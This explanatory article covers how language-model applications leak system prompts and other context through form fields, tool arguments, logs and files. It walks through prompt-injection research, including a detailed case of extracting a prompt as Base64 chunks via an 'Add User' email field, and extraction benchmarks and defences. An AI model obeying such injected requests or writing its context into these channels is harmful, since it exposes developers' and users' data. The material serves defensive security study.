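# How language models leak system prompts and other data through the fields, logs, databases and files they write to

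## What are write channels, system prompts and indirect prompt injection?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece (a token) at a time. Companies build these models into ordinary software, such as a support assistant that opens tickets, an email client that drafts answers, or a recruiting tool that scores applications. In these applications, the model's output goes to form fields, logs, databases and files as well as the chat window, and each of these places has its own readers. If the output contains confidential data that one of those readers has no right to see, the application has leaked it, even if the chat looked harmless. Security people call this kind of leak exfiltration.

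The confidential data is often the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions. The application places it before the user's messages and usually does not show it to the user. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of a prompt telling the model that it is a helpful financial assistant and should answer concisely. Real system prompts can also contain business rules and security-relevant details, and some companies regard them as commercial secrets.

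### One request on its way through an application

Take an online shop whose assistant can look up orders and open refund tickets. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken.

Before the model responds, the application assembles the context, which is all the text the model can read when producing its next output. The system prompt goes in first, along with descriptions of the actions the model may request. According to *Function calling*, an OpenAI guide for developers, these descriptions become part of the system message. The customer's complaint comes next, followed by whatever the software has fetched to help with the answer, such as the order record, the returns policy and perhaps the lamp's product page with its customer reviews.

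*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes each of these pieces as a message with a role: "system", "user", "assistant" for the model's own earlier output, or "tool" for results from software. The application flattens the list of messages into a single string, in which the roles are only markers, and feeds it to the model.

The model now generates tokens that form either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request that the application carries out, not the model. For the broken lamp, the tool call would name a function that creates tickets and fill in its arguments: an order number, a category and a free-text description of the problem. As OpenAI describes the process, the application sends the model the request and a list of tools, receives a tool call, runs its own code with the arguments, and sends back the result. The model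 then returns a final reply or more tool calls. Each result is added to the context for the next round, so text returned by a tool can influence the model's next action.

The developer describes every argument in a schema, and a strict setting forces the model's output to fit it. In the guide's weather example, the temperature unit must come from a short list of permitted values, but the location is a string, which can hold any text. A check on the location's type would therefore accept a paragraph of the system prompt as well as "Paris".

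### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Suppose one of those lamp reviews contains a sentence addressed to the assistant. The developer intended the system prompt as instructions and the review as data, but the model may not separate them. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that the model does not distinguish between instructions and data and only predicts the next token in a string.

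He compares prompt injection to an older weakness, SQL injection. For years attackers typed fragments of SQL, the language programs use to query databases, into web forms, and the database executed them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, in which the program sets the structure of the query before inserting the user's input, so the database cannot parse the input as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the same fix does not carry over to language models because natural language, unlike SQL, has no grammar that a parser can use to separate code from data, and because training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

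The role markers should help, since developers train models to give system text more authority than user text and to treat tool results as information without authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the markers determine how models represent roles internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each role's markers and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise the role from the model's internal activity. Because the wording was the same for every role, the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. They then took 200 real conversations and relabelled the users' messages as tool output. The probes still put the probability of "user" at 76 to 88 percent across the four models tested, which shows that the style of the text affected the internal representation of its role more than the label did.

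This also affected behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send a file to an outsider, the attack worked 2 percent of the time when the planted command registered least as user text, and 70 percent of the time when it registered most. The four models tested are open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may represent roles differently.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that such attacks cannot be perfectly prevented when instructions and data share one internal representation and nothing in the architecture enforces a separation. The proof doesn't measure how often attacks succeed, and many fail. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) ran 5,200 trials on 13 models, using instructions that other people had planted on public web pages. Compliance peaked at 8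 percent, among smaller models that received the page as plain text, and dropped to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent when the input preserved the page's structure. But most of those instructions were crude, with 54 templates accounting for 95 percent of them. Attackers who adapt their wording to the target do far better. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which human testers routinely reached a 100 percent success rate against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

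### Why "do not reveal these instructions" is only more text

Many developers add a line to the system prompt that forbids the model to disclose the prompt. The line is an instruction in the same context as the text it should protect, and no software enforces it. It makes disclosure less likely, but everything else in the context also influences the output.

*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) tested four extraction methods against chatbots, with and without such a line, and scored how much of the prompt's core each method recovered. With the line added, the simplest method's score fell from 13.44 to 2.67, while the most effective method's fell only from 24.92 to 14.81. The other two methods, which were weak to begin with, did slightly better with the line in place. The line is therefore worth having against someone who simply asks for the prompt,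 but it only partly hinders someone who has put work into the request.

An instruction to keep a secret can also fail in a way a developer wouldn't think to forbid. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes an experiment in which the system prompt contained a secret code and an order never to reveal it. One model, minimax-m1, refused to repeat its system message, explained that doing so would expose the code, and printed the code in that explanation. Because the code was in its context, the model could include it in any sentence it wrote, even a refusal.

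*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes natural-language warnings, like delimiters and role labels, as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, naming it after SQL injection. Willison (2025) recalls in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he meant it to describe the mixing of trusted and untrusted content in one context. The term now covers two situations, which differ in who the attacker is and what the attacker controls.

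In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the manipulating instruction. The attacker needs only access to the application, as when a customer of the lamp shop tries to talk the assistant into revealing its system prompt. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the instruction in content that the model reads while working for someone else. The attacker needs control of a resource, such as a web page, an email or a document, and may never use the application. David C gives the example of a job candidate who sends in a CV with a hidden line telling the model to approve it when a recruiter uses the model to screen applications.

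Direct and indirect attacks also tend to have different victims. A direct attacker usually wants what the developer or the company put into the context. An indirect attacker can also target the user's own mail, files and conversation, and NIST observes that the person harmed is often the model's primary user.

Early researchers assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues named the attack, classified its threats and tested many of them. They built mock applications on OpenAI's models, with tools for searching, fetching web pages, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and storing notes. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, by hiding instructions in the HTML comments of a web page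 on their own machine, where a reader of the page would not see them.

In one Bing Chat session, a researcher played a journalist asking about the weather. Following the hidden instructions, the assistant made small talk, got the journalist to give a name, and offered a link to an "exclusive" community. The link's address contained the name in scrambled form, so clicking it would have sent the name to that site. In the mock email client, the model forwarded the planted instruction to the user's contacts. In the application with a note store, it saved part of the instruction as a note. When the researchers reset the session and asked the model to recall the last conversation, it began following the instruction again.

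In these demonstrations, the mock tools returned prepared content, and the researchers published examples without success rates. An attack on the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot became much less effective when the planted comment was inside a larger program. The work did establish that data and instructions "are not disentangled", as the researchers put it, so retrieved text could steer a model much as typed text could.

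Planted instructions now appear on ordinary websites. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two services that scan internet-facing machines, and confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions on some 11,700 pages. Roughly 70 percent were in parts of the page that a browser never displays. Many serve purposes other than theft, such as boosting a reputation, keeping AI systems off a site's content or identifying automated visitors. Recorded incidents remain fairly few, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reported that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranked prompt injection first for the third time running in its August 2026 list for language-model applications.

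### Write channels and read paths

For an injected instruction to steal data, the data must reach the attacker, and the chat reply is only one route. A write channel is any place outside the chat reply where the model's output ends up, such as a form field, a tool argument, a record, a log or a file. A read path is how an attacker gets to see what the model wrote.

The lamp shop has several write channels. When the assistant opens a ticket, it fills in the description field, which the customer can read on the "my requests" page. The application also logs every tool call with its arguments so that engineers can trace faults, and an outside contractor with access to the dashboard can read the log. If the assistant saves a delivery note, the note goes into a row in the customer database, and everyone who shares that business account sees it at the next order. If it writes up a long complaint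 as a file in a shared folder, anyone with the link can open the file. All of these channels are meant to be read, so a leak occurs when the assistant's text includes something their readers shouldn't see.

Web searches and page requests are also write channels. Most software treats them as reading, but the search terms and page address are model output sent to someone else's server. Greshake and colleagues list both as ways to send stolen information to an attacker. Costa and colleagues assume an attacker who never sees the model's replies and works only from tool calls, their arguments and their visible effects, including effects as small as a change in a website's visitor statistics.

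Text in a write channel may also be encoded. *Base-N Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) specifies Base64, which represents any sequence of bytes in an alphabet of 64 ordinary characters, for use in systems that accept only plain text. Base64 uses no key, so anyone can decode the text and recover the original exactly.

The chat and the write channel differ most in an intent-based assistant, which matches each request to one of a fixed set of actions, fills in that action's parameters and replies with a template. Users never see model-written text in the chat, but one such assistant still leaked its system prompt through a form field.

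## How was a system prompt taken from an assistant limited to fixed replies?

*Exploiting LLM Write Primitives*, a January 2026 post by Winston Ho, a senior engineer at the security company Praetorian, describes an attack on an assistant in an enterprise management application. A "write primitive" is security jargon for any means of putting chosen data somewhere in a system. People used the assistant to add users, search for devices and change settings. It replied only in fixed sentences, but Ho obtained its system prompt by getting the model to write it into a form.

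### An assistant that fills in forms

Google Cloud's *Dialogflow ES basics* describes a standard version of the intent-based design. The developer defines categories of request, called intents, and gives each one an action and responses written in advance. When a request matches an intent, Dialogflow passes the application the action and its parameters, which are values extracted from the user's words. Each parameter has a type that determines how Dialogflow extracts its value.

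Ho's target worked the same way, with a language model matching requests to intents and extracting the values. If someone asked it to add a user named John and gave John's email address, the model chose the "Add User" intent and extracted the name and address, which then appeared in the form for creating users. The chat then showed a stock message asking the person to check the details and click "Add". A request that matched no intent got a generic help message.

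A user who asked for the system prompt would therefore have seen the help message, however cleverly they phrased the request. Ho thinks the developers probably chose this architecture as a security control, reasoning that a model that can't write free text in the chat can't leak anything there. Ho doesn't quote the developers, so this is a guess at their motives, though a plausible one.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) recommend a similar design, the "action-selector" pattern, in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. The model only translates a request into one or more predefined actions and never sees what those actions return. They call agents built this way immune to prompt injection. Their example is a customer service bot that can fetch a link to the customer's last order, or point the customer to the settings page for a password or a payment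 method. None of these actions includes any input written by the model, so an attacker who manipulates its choice gets, at worst, the wrong link.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also allow actions with blanks for the agent to fill in, such as the variables in a prepared database query. "Add User" is an action of this kind. The developers fixed the action and the reply, but the model still wrote the name and the email address.

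When a language model extracts a parameter, it generates the value and can draw on the system prompt as well as the request. In Dialogflow's description, by contrast, the value comes from what the user typed. The model normally reproduces the address in the request because the request calls for that, but nothing in Ho's target prevented it from writing something else.

### Prompt text in the email field

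Ho's request had to match a valid intent, or the assistant would have returned the help message. It also had to tell the model what to write. So Ho asked the assistant to add a user and described the email address as an encoded copy of the start of the conversation. In the model's input, the conversation starts with the system prompt.

The assistant treated this as an ordinary request to add a user. It opened the form, put a long string of letters and digits in the email field and showed its usual message about checking the details. The decoded string begins "You are an administrative assistant for an enterprise management system" and breaks off partway through the next sentence.

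Ho gives three reasons for asking for the text in Base64: it fits text with line breaks into a one-line field, it might slip past a content filter, and it gives clean output. Ho doesn't report that the application had a content filter. The form didn't require a valid email address, since it accepted the Base64 string, which can't contain an "@". One of Praetorian's recommended fixes is to make the field accept only valid addresses.

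Ho used a direct prompt injection and read the result on the same screen, so reading it required no access beyond Ho's account. Ho may not even have needed to create a user, because the form displayed its contents for review before anyone clicked "Add". That review step helps an honest user catch wrong entries, but here it showed the prompt to the attacker.

### Forty requests for 4,000 characters

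The published string is 136 characters long, not counting a stray space in the web page's copy, and decodes to 100 characters of prompt, including a trailing space. Base64 encodes every three bytes as four characters, and each plain English character takes one byte. The 100 characters therefore make 33 full groups of three bytes, with one byte left over. Two equals signs pad the last byte's group to four characters, for a total of 34 groups of four, or 136 characters.

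Ho writes that the email field cut the output off at approximately 100 characters. The decoded text is about that long, but the encoded string in the field is longer. If the field had cut the encoded string at 100 characters, it would have held 25 groups, which decode to 75 characters of prompt. The text would have stopped after the first two letters of "Your role", and the string would have had no equals signs at the end. The published string ends in two equals signs, so the text was shortened before it was encoded. Ho went on to ask for pieces of 100 characters, so this string may have come from a request for only the first 100. The model may also have stopped there by itself.

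Ho got around the limit, whatever its cause, by adding a starting position to each request. Ho asked for the text from position 0, then 100, then 200 and so on. Each request produced one piece of the text in a new "Add User" form, and Ho joined the pieces into what the post calls the full system prompt. Ho doesn't give the prompt's length.

At 100 characters per request, extracting a 4,000-character prompt takes 40 requests. If the limit had applied to the encoded string, each request would have returned only 75 characters of the prompt, and extracting it would have taken 54. At one request a minute, either would take less than an hour.

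Many commercial prompts are longer than that. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) audited leaked or publicly disclosed system prompts from 88 AI products and found that their average length rose from about 9,000 characters in 2024 to more than 30,000 in 2025. Extracting prompts of those lengths would take about 90 requests and more than 300, respectively. About 70 percent of the collection consists of general chatbots and coding assistants, whose prompts are probably longer than that of a tool for filling in forms. A script could easily send 300 requests, but a long run of nearly identical "Add User" requests would stand out to anyone reading the application's logs.

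The extracted pieces may not line up exactly. A model processes tokens rather than single characters, so its estimate of where character 2,300 begins may be off by a few characters, which would make neighbouring pieces overlap or leave a gap. Praetorian printed only the first piece, so readers cannot check whether the pieces line up.

### A second field, and how far the result reaches

Ho next tried the device search with a request worded to trigger the "Search Device" intent. The assistant put encoded prompt text into the search box, while the chat showed only that a search had been entered. According to Ho, every intent that filled in a form field had the same weakness, though the post describes only these two.

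The same leak through a second field, in an unrelated part of the application, rules out a badly built email form as the explanation. It suggests the cause is what the two actions share, a model that has the system prompt and writes the field's value.

Ho then concludes more generally that any "field, log, database entry, or file" the model can write to is a potential exfiltration channel. Both demonstrations used form fields visible on the attacker's own screen. With a log or a database record, the attacker also needs a way to read what the model wrote, and the test did not involve one. The test also did not involve planted instructions, another user's data or an attacker without access to the assistant.

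The post also doesn't show how easily the attack would work elsewhere. Ho names neither the application nor the model. He reports that the model complied with each request for a piece of the prompt, but he doesn't give the number of attempts or mention any wordings that failed. One success proves that templated replies did not protect this application's prompt, but developers can't use it to estimate the odds for a different model and a different form.

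### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

Language models are good at writing system prompts, so a supposed extraction is hard to trust. A model could have used the look of the application to make up the sentence that Ho decoded. Ho does not report comparing the sentence with the developers' original or extracting the same piece more than once.

The text is nonetheless probably real, because models often repeat their prompts when asked. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, tried simple requests on 11 models whose prompts they knew. Their best guess contained at least 90 percent of the prompt's tokens, in the right order, for 68 to 95 percent of prompts, depending on the model. The models are old and none was set up to protect its prompt, so the figures are only a rough guide to Ho's case.

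An attacker does not have the true prompt to compare with, so the same study tested a way to judge extractions without it. The researchers wrote five requests, had GPT-4 paraphrase them into a hundred more, and for most models sent all 105 for each prompt. They reasoned that a model copying a text will produce the same text each time, while a model inventing one will tend to vary. They trained a small separate model on 16,000 extractions to estimate how much of the true prompt an extraction contained, given the other extractions of the same prompt. When this estimate was above 90 percent, the extraction was successful more than 90 percent of the time for nearly all the models they plotted. For the weakest model, Alpaca-7B, the figure was 80 percent.

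"Success" here means that the extracted text contains the prompt. Adding invented sentences to a complete copy would not lower the score, so a high estimate is better evidence that the text contains the prompt than that every line belongs to it.

In March 2024, Zhang and colleagues extracted the system prompt of Claude 3, a commercial model, and compared it with a version Anthropic had published, dated March 4. They extracted the prompt on March 13 by asking for it in other languages and translating the answers back into English. Most of it matched, but three sentences were missing and one was new. The differences were the same in every language, so the researchers thought it plausible that Anthropic had changed the prompt in the meantime. They may well be right, but a model that always skipped the same three sentences would have produced the same evidence.

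Agreement can also be misleading when the text is generic. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used an agent that tries different ways of extracting system prompts on 41 models. They converted each extraction into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, both when the agent repeated one approach and when it switched to another. They counted an average similarity of 0.7 or more as a successful extraction. All 41 models met that threshold, but fewer than half would have met a threshold of 0.85.

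In the researchers' worked example, two approaches to one model produced descriptions of an assistant that is helpful, safe and truthful and declines harmful or illegal requests. The descriptions had a similarity of 0.891, and the researchers counted this as a success with high confidence. But the descriptions would fit almost any commercial assistant, and a model could produce them twice without reading them in its context. The researchers graded 68 percent of the extractions as containing only basic identity and generic guidelines of this kind, and 2 percent as verbatim.

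Eleven of the 41 models also named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never gave the right one in repeated attempts. They had all passed the consistency test. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures agreement rather than accuracy.

The results were better where the researchers had a reference text to check against. The prompt they extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the one its developer, xAI, had published. For a component of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, the similarity to text recovered from the installed software was 0.94. In controlled runs with known prompts, consistency and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. Consistency is therefore a useful signal of accuracy, but these scores measure similarity in meaning, and two texts with similar meanings can still differ in the exact wording, a number or a password.

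People who collect leaked prompts use similar checks. Lin and colleagues asked the maintainers of the collections they used, who said that they extract each prompt several times in separate chat sessions and check that it is coherent and plausible for the product. Separate sessions matter because, within one session, the model may copy its earlier answer from the context.

The researchers then compared the collections with one another. They found a second copy for 50 of the 88 products, while the other 38 appeared in only one collection. For 22 of the 50, the best match overlapped by more than 70 percent. A low overlap doesn't show that a prompt is fake. For Claude Opus 4.6, one collection held 102,000 characters, and another, which included the full descriptions of the tools, held 237,000. The overlap is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of both texts,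 so it would be only about 60 percent even if the longer version contained all of the shorter one. A near-perfect overlap may mean only that one collector copied from another.

When a prompt leaks through a form field, a tester can run these checks while retrieving the text. If the tester requests 100-character pieces starting every 50 characters, nearly all of the text arrives twice. A 4,000-character prompt then takes 79 requests instead of 40. If the overlapping halves agree, and the same passage also comes back in a new session and through the search box, the model is unlikely to have invented the text.

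Encoding adds some errors, most of which are easy to spot. One wrong Base64 character damages one or two letters, while a missing character makes the rest of the piece decode to gibberish. It is harder to notice when the model encodes a slightly different sentence from the one in its prompt, because the result decodes perfectly. The only way to detect that error is to compare the text with the results of the overlapping requests or with the original prompt.

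A tester working for the application's owner can ask for the system prompt that was running at the time and compare it line by line with the extracted text. Before the test, the owner can also add a canary to the prompt, which is a harmless unique string such as a random twelve-digit number. A model has one chance in a trillion of guessing that number, so if it appears in a decoded form field, it came from the prompt. Finding the canary doesn't show that the sentences around it are accurate, so the tester still has to compare those with the original.

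## How much harm does a leaked system prompt do?

Security people disagree about whether a leak like the one through Ho's form is a vulnerability. Some regard a system prompt as ordinary configuration that any patient user will eventually piece together. Others consider it confidential property and say it helps an attacker plan the next step.

### The case that a prompt is not a secret

OWASP gave prompt leakage its own entry, in seventh place, in the 2025 edition of its risk list. Yet in that entry, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, OWASP tells developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or use it as a security control.

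OWASP argues that the damage comes from what developers put in the prompt or expect it to do. The mistake is, for example, storing a database password in the prompt, or describing what administrators may do and relying on the model to enforce those access rules. OWASP adds that hiding the wording achieves little, because attackers can work out many of the rules by using the application and watching how it responds.

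The harm from leaking a limit in a system prompt depends on what enforces that limit. OWASP gives the example of a bank chatbot whose prompt includes a daily transaction limit of $5,000 and a total loan amount of $10,000, and warns that attackers who learn this could get around the limits. If the bank's payment system rejects anything above $5,000, the attacker learns only what any customer could find out by trying. The leak matters if the model is the only thing enforcing the limit, but even then an attacker might persuade the model to ignore it without ever seeing the prompt.

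Some developers don't hide their prompts. Anthropic and xAI have published some of theirs. Zheng and colleagues tested two coding assistants, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, whose prompts anyone can recover from the public source code.

Developers who pay for a model also have reason to want openness about hidden instructions, which may override their own. In August 2025, Willison looked at instructions that OpenAI's GPT-5 model appeared to receive in addition to those developers sent it. He asked for official documentation: "I want to know everything that is being fed into the model" (Willison, 2025).

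### What a prompt can tell an attacker

In January 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained the system prompt of ChatGPT Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser for its user. Willison (2025) published long extracts in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* and called the prompt "better written documentation than any of the official sources."

The prompt instructed Operator to ask the user for confirmation before the final step of any task with outside effects, such as a purchase, a deletion or a message, and not to ask before intermediate steps, such as putting an item in a shopping cart. Operator was to ignore any on-screen instructions as probable phishing or prompt injection. It was also to let the user solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Other rules covered song lyrics, gambling and the identification of people in photographs. The last part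 listed the agent's tools for moving the mouse, clicking, dragging and typing.

Operator's system prompt can help an honest user know when to expect a question, but an attacker can use it to learn which steps Operator takes without asking. The attacker can also learn that at least part of Operator's protection against planted instructions is a sentence in the prompt.

Three weeks later Rehberger demonstrated an attack that used such a gap. Willison (2025) reported in *ChatGPT Operator* that some web forms send text while the user is still typing, so the confirmation before submission came too late. Willison doesn't say that the leaked prompt led Rehberger to the attack, and Rehberger may not have needed it, since anyone using Operator could see when it asked for confirmation.

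Zheng and colleagues describe a similar disclosure from Claude Code, which printed its entire 6,973-token system prompt when asked. Its subagents, which are helper models with narrower jobs, refused at first but disclosed their prompts when Claude Code used an extraction strategy on them. The recovered text showed which subagent could only read files and which commands another should never run without an explicit request. Zheng and colleagues regard extraction as reconnaissance for later attacks. If a prompt permits detailed answers in an educational setting, for example, an attacker who has read it can claim to be a teacher.

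A leaked prompt would do more direct damage if it contained credentials. OWASP describes a hypothetical attacker who finds a tool's login details in a leaked prompt and uses them elsewhere. In its second scenario, an attacker learns that a prompt forbids running code and then uses prompt injection to get around the ban. OWASP names no real incident for either scenario.

Some maintainers of security records count the exposure of a system prompt as a vulnerability, as a documented case from July 2026 shows. Open WebUI is a web interface that organisations can use to offer language models to their staff. When an ordinary user logged in, the application requested a list of available models, and the response included the system prompts that administrators had set for those models. OSV's *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User [Non-Admin]* (2026), an entry in a public database of software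 vulnerabilities, rates the flaw's severity as medium, at 6.5 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity or availability.

The advisory cites OWASP's 2025 entry in support, although OWASP says there that a system prompt is not a secret. The two positions can be reconciled. In Open WebUI, ordinary software, without the model's involvement, sent users something from the administrators' settings, and that is a fault whatever the prompts contained.

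### What OWASP changed in 2026

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list on 3 August. According to a summary by the security vendor Invicti, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP renamed the entry "Hidden Context Exposure" and moved it from seventh to eighth place. The entry now covers everything in the context that the user isn't meant to see, including tool descriptions and policy text that the application retrieves.

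OWASP kept its advice that developers should assume an attacker can discover all of this. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, adds that developers should not rely on hidden context alone for authorisation or policy enforcement. But Invicti also says OWASP treats exposure as something that amplifies other risks, with a severity ranging from informational to critical. Knowing the application's rules helps an attacker aim an injection, and knowing its tools shows them what an injection could make the model do.

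*Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, by the training company SecureFlag, gives an example from the middle of that range. An attacker extracts the descriptions of an assistant's tools. The descriptions contain no password, and the attacker has not yet broken any rule, but now knows each tool's name and parameters. If the application has write channels, an attacker who knows that a ticket tool has a free-text description field knows where to direct the model's output.

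Under the 2026 position, then, a prompt with harmless contents can leak without much consequence, but developers still shouldn't build anything that depends on the prompt staying hidden.

### How well extraction through chat works

The argument that hiding prompts is futile depends on extraction being easy. Research on the question goes back to 2022, when Perez and Ribeiro studied prompt leaking as one goal of prompt injection. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues measured how often simple requests succeeded, and other researchers then automated the search for better ones. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes the main steps. The PLeak method uses stand-in models to find requests that also work on other models. The Raccoon benchmark covers 14 categories of extraction strategy. LeakAgent uses reinforcement learning to train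 an attacking model, rewarding it for successful leaks.

Nayan and colleagues count a leak as any unauthorised reconstruction of the protected instructions, whether it is verbatim, nearly verbatim or only equivalent in meaning. Recovering the exact text is very different from recovering only its meaning, so a success rate means little unless readers know which kinds of reconstruction it counts.

Measures of word overlap can score a wrong extraction above a correct one. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* includes an example in which the original prompt tells an agent to access the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise them. An extraction that tells the agent to refuse to do each of these things scores 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Another extraction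 gives the correct task in different words and scores 27.

The researchers therefore also counted how many of the original prompt's key terms, such as the names of its operations and constraints, each extraction contained. They tested six extraction methods on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, using 150 prompts of about 100 to more than 4,000 tokens. Their own method recovered an average of 31 percent of the key terms, compared with 17 percent for a direct request. In a separate test of a baseline attack, scores fell as the prompts grew longer and more structured, and fell again when the application showed only the final answer.

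They also attacked six agents that operate a phone, a browser or a desktop computer. The attacker put a visible request on a web page, and the agent read it from the screen and typed text from its prompt into the page. This is extraction through a write channel. Methods that work in a chat often failed on these agents. The five older methods recovered none of the key terms in 24 of 30 combinations of method and agent. The new method recovered between 4 and 77 percent of the terms, depending on the agent.

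For more recent models, the best figures come from the controlled tests by Zheng and colleagues, who gave four models known prompts and measured how close in meaning the extracted text came to the original, with 1 as a perfect match:

| Model | No protection | "Do not reveal" line | Detailed warning about attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
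| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |

The simple line reduced the average by 6 percent. The detailed warning, which described known extraction techniques and how to respond to them, reduced it by 18 percent. The scores measure meaning rather than wording, so they suggest that attackers can usually learn the gist of a prompt but don't show whether they can copy it word for word.

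The same researchers tested 41 commercial models whose system prompts they didn't know. Of these, 33 described their instructions after a single request to talk about themselves. The other eight, mostly from OpenAI's GPT family, did so only after a longer conversation. All these figures date from January 2026, and providers have released newer models since.

An attacker can get better results against a specific product. The prompt extracted from Gemini CLI had a similarity of 0.872 to the prompt in the source code, while the one extracted from Codex CLI reached only 0.671. A company would have to test its own application to find out how exposed its prompt is.

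Nayan and colleagues built AdvGuard, a detector that checks both single messages and the pattern of a whole conversation for extraction attempts. With AdvGuard in place, two automated attacks recovered an exact copy of the prompt in at most 1 percent of cases. But it examines only what the user types, so it would not check an instruction planted in a web page, and the researchers exclude attacks that arrive solely through documents or tools.

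### Whether a stolen prompt helps the next attack

A leaked prompt plausibly makes other attacks easier, but few experiments have measured the effect. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* tested injections meant to make GPT-4o print a set phrase against its instructions. The injections worked 13 percent of the time without an extracted prompt and between 41 and 77 percent of the time when they included one, depending on the extraction method.

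Some of this apparently large benefit may have come from the researchers' changes to the rest of the injection's wording. With the weakest extraction method, the reconstructions contained only 0.3 percent of the original's key terms, yet the injection's success rate still tripled. Most of that gain probably came from the new wording or from the presence of text that looked like a prompt.

A fairer comparison includes only the injections that used the new wording. These succeeded 41 percent of the time with the nearly empty reconstructions and 77 percent with the best ones, so accurate content probably helps. The relationship is loose, though, since one method that recovered 10 percent of the key terms led to more successful injections than another that recovered 20 percent. Making an old model print a harmless phrase is also very different from making a company's agent move money or send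 out files.

### A prompt leak as a test of the channel

A leak can be serious even if the prompt is worthless, because it shows that other text from the model's context could leak the same way. A form field that accepts 100 characters of instructions will also accept 100 characters of a customer's address or a contract, unless the software checks what the model has written.

The system prompt is convenient to test with because nearly every application has one and extracting it exposes nobody's personal data. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) similarly used a canary, which they gave to an agent whose tools only recorded their arguments. If the canary appeared in a request to an outside address, it meant the agent had leaked it.

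A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because a model may withhold one kind of text but disclose another. In Rahman and Kim's tests of one attack template, GPT-4o sent the canary in all 10 trials when the planted text described it as a signature, and in none of 20 when the text described it as a credential. A model that refuses to put its system prompt in a form might still enter a customer's phone number.

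A successful extraction also doesn't show whose data is at risk. In Ho's case, the context may have held little more than the prompt and Ho's own requests. An attacker needs a read path to reach another customer's data. In addition, either the application must load shared records into the context, or an indirect injection must take effect in that customer's session.

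## Why does locking the chat leave the leak open?

The developers of Ho's target controlled every sentence the assistant could show in the chat, yet the system prompt came out through a form. For an attacker to obtain a secret from a language model's output, four things have to be true at once:

- The secret is in the model's context.
- The attacker can influence what the model writes.
- The model can vary the content of at least one write.
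- The attacker has a read path to that write.

Removing any one of these conditions stops the attack. If the application keeps the secret out of the context, the model has nothing to copy. If ordinary software fills in every value, the model has nowhere to put the secret. If only people who already know the secret can read the record, they learn nothing new from it. Removing the attacker's influence stops deliberate theft but not accidents because, as Costa and colleagues note, models misread requests and make unnecessary tool calls even when all their data is trustworthy.

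Locking the chat replaces free text with fixed sentences in only one of the places the model writes to. In Ho's application, the system prompt was still in the context, Ho could still type requests, and the model still filled in the form, which Ho could see on screen.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, break leakage into similar stages. An application selects private content, adds it to the context, runs the model and exposes some result to the attacker, such as an answer, a tool argument or a tool's output. They distinguish internal exposure, where private content influences the model's work, from external leakage, where the attacker can recover that content from something visible. In their tests, agents with a memory of past conversations leaked nearly all of what they had retrieved. Systems that looked things up in documents leaked often, but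 only part of the content. For agents with tools, leakage depended heavily on which outputs the attacker could see and which company's model was running.

Huang and colleagues also report that generic requests for everything in the context often fail because the model works on its broader task instead. An effective request identifies the content and asks for it in a form that one of the application's outputs will accept. Ho's request did both by pointing to the start of the conversation and presenting it as an email address.

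Someone who reviews only the chat will not see any of this. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) reports that network requests, file operations and database writes happen in intermediate steps and need not appear in the final reply. Most of the successful attacks in the paper's tests got past checks of that reply.

### The lethal trifecta, and who counts as outside

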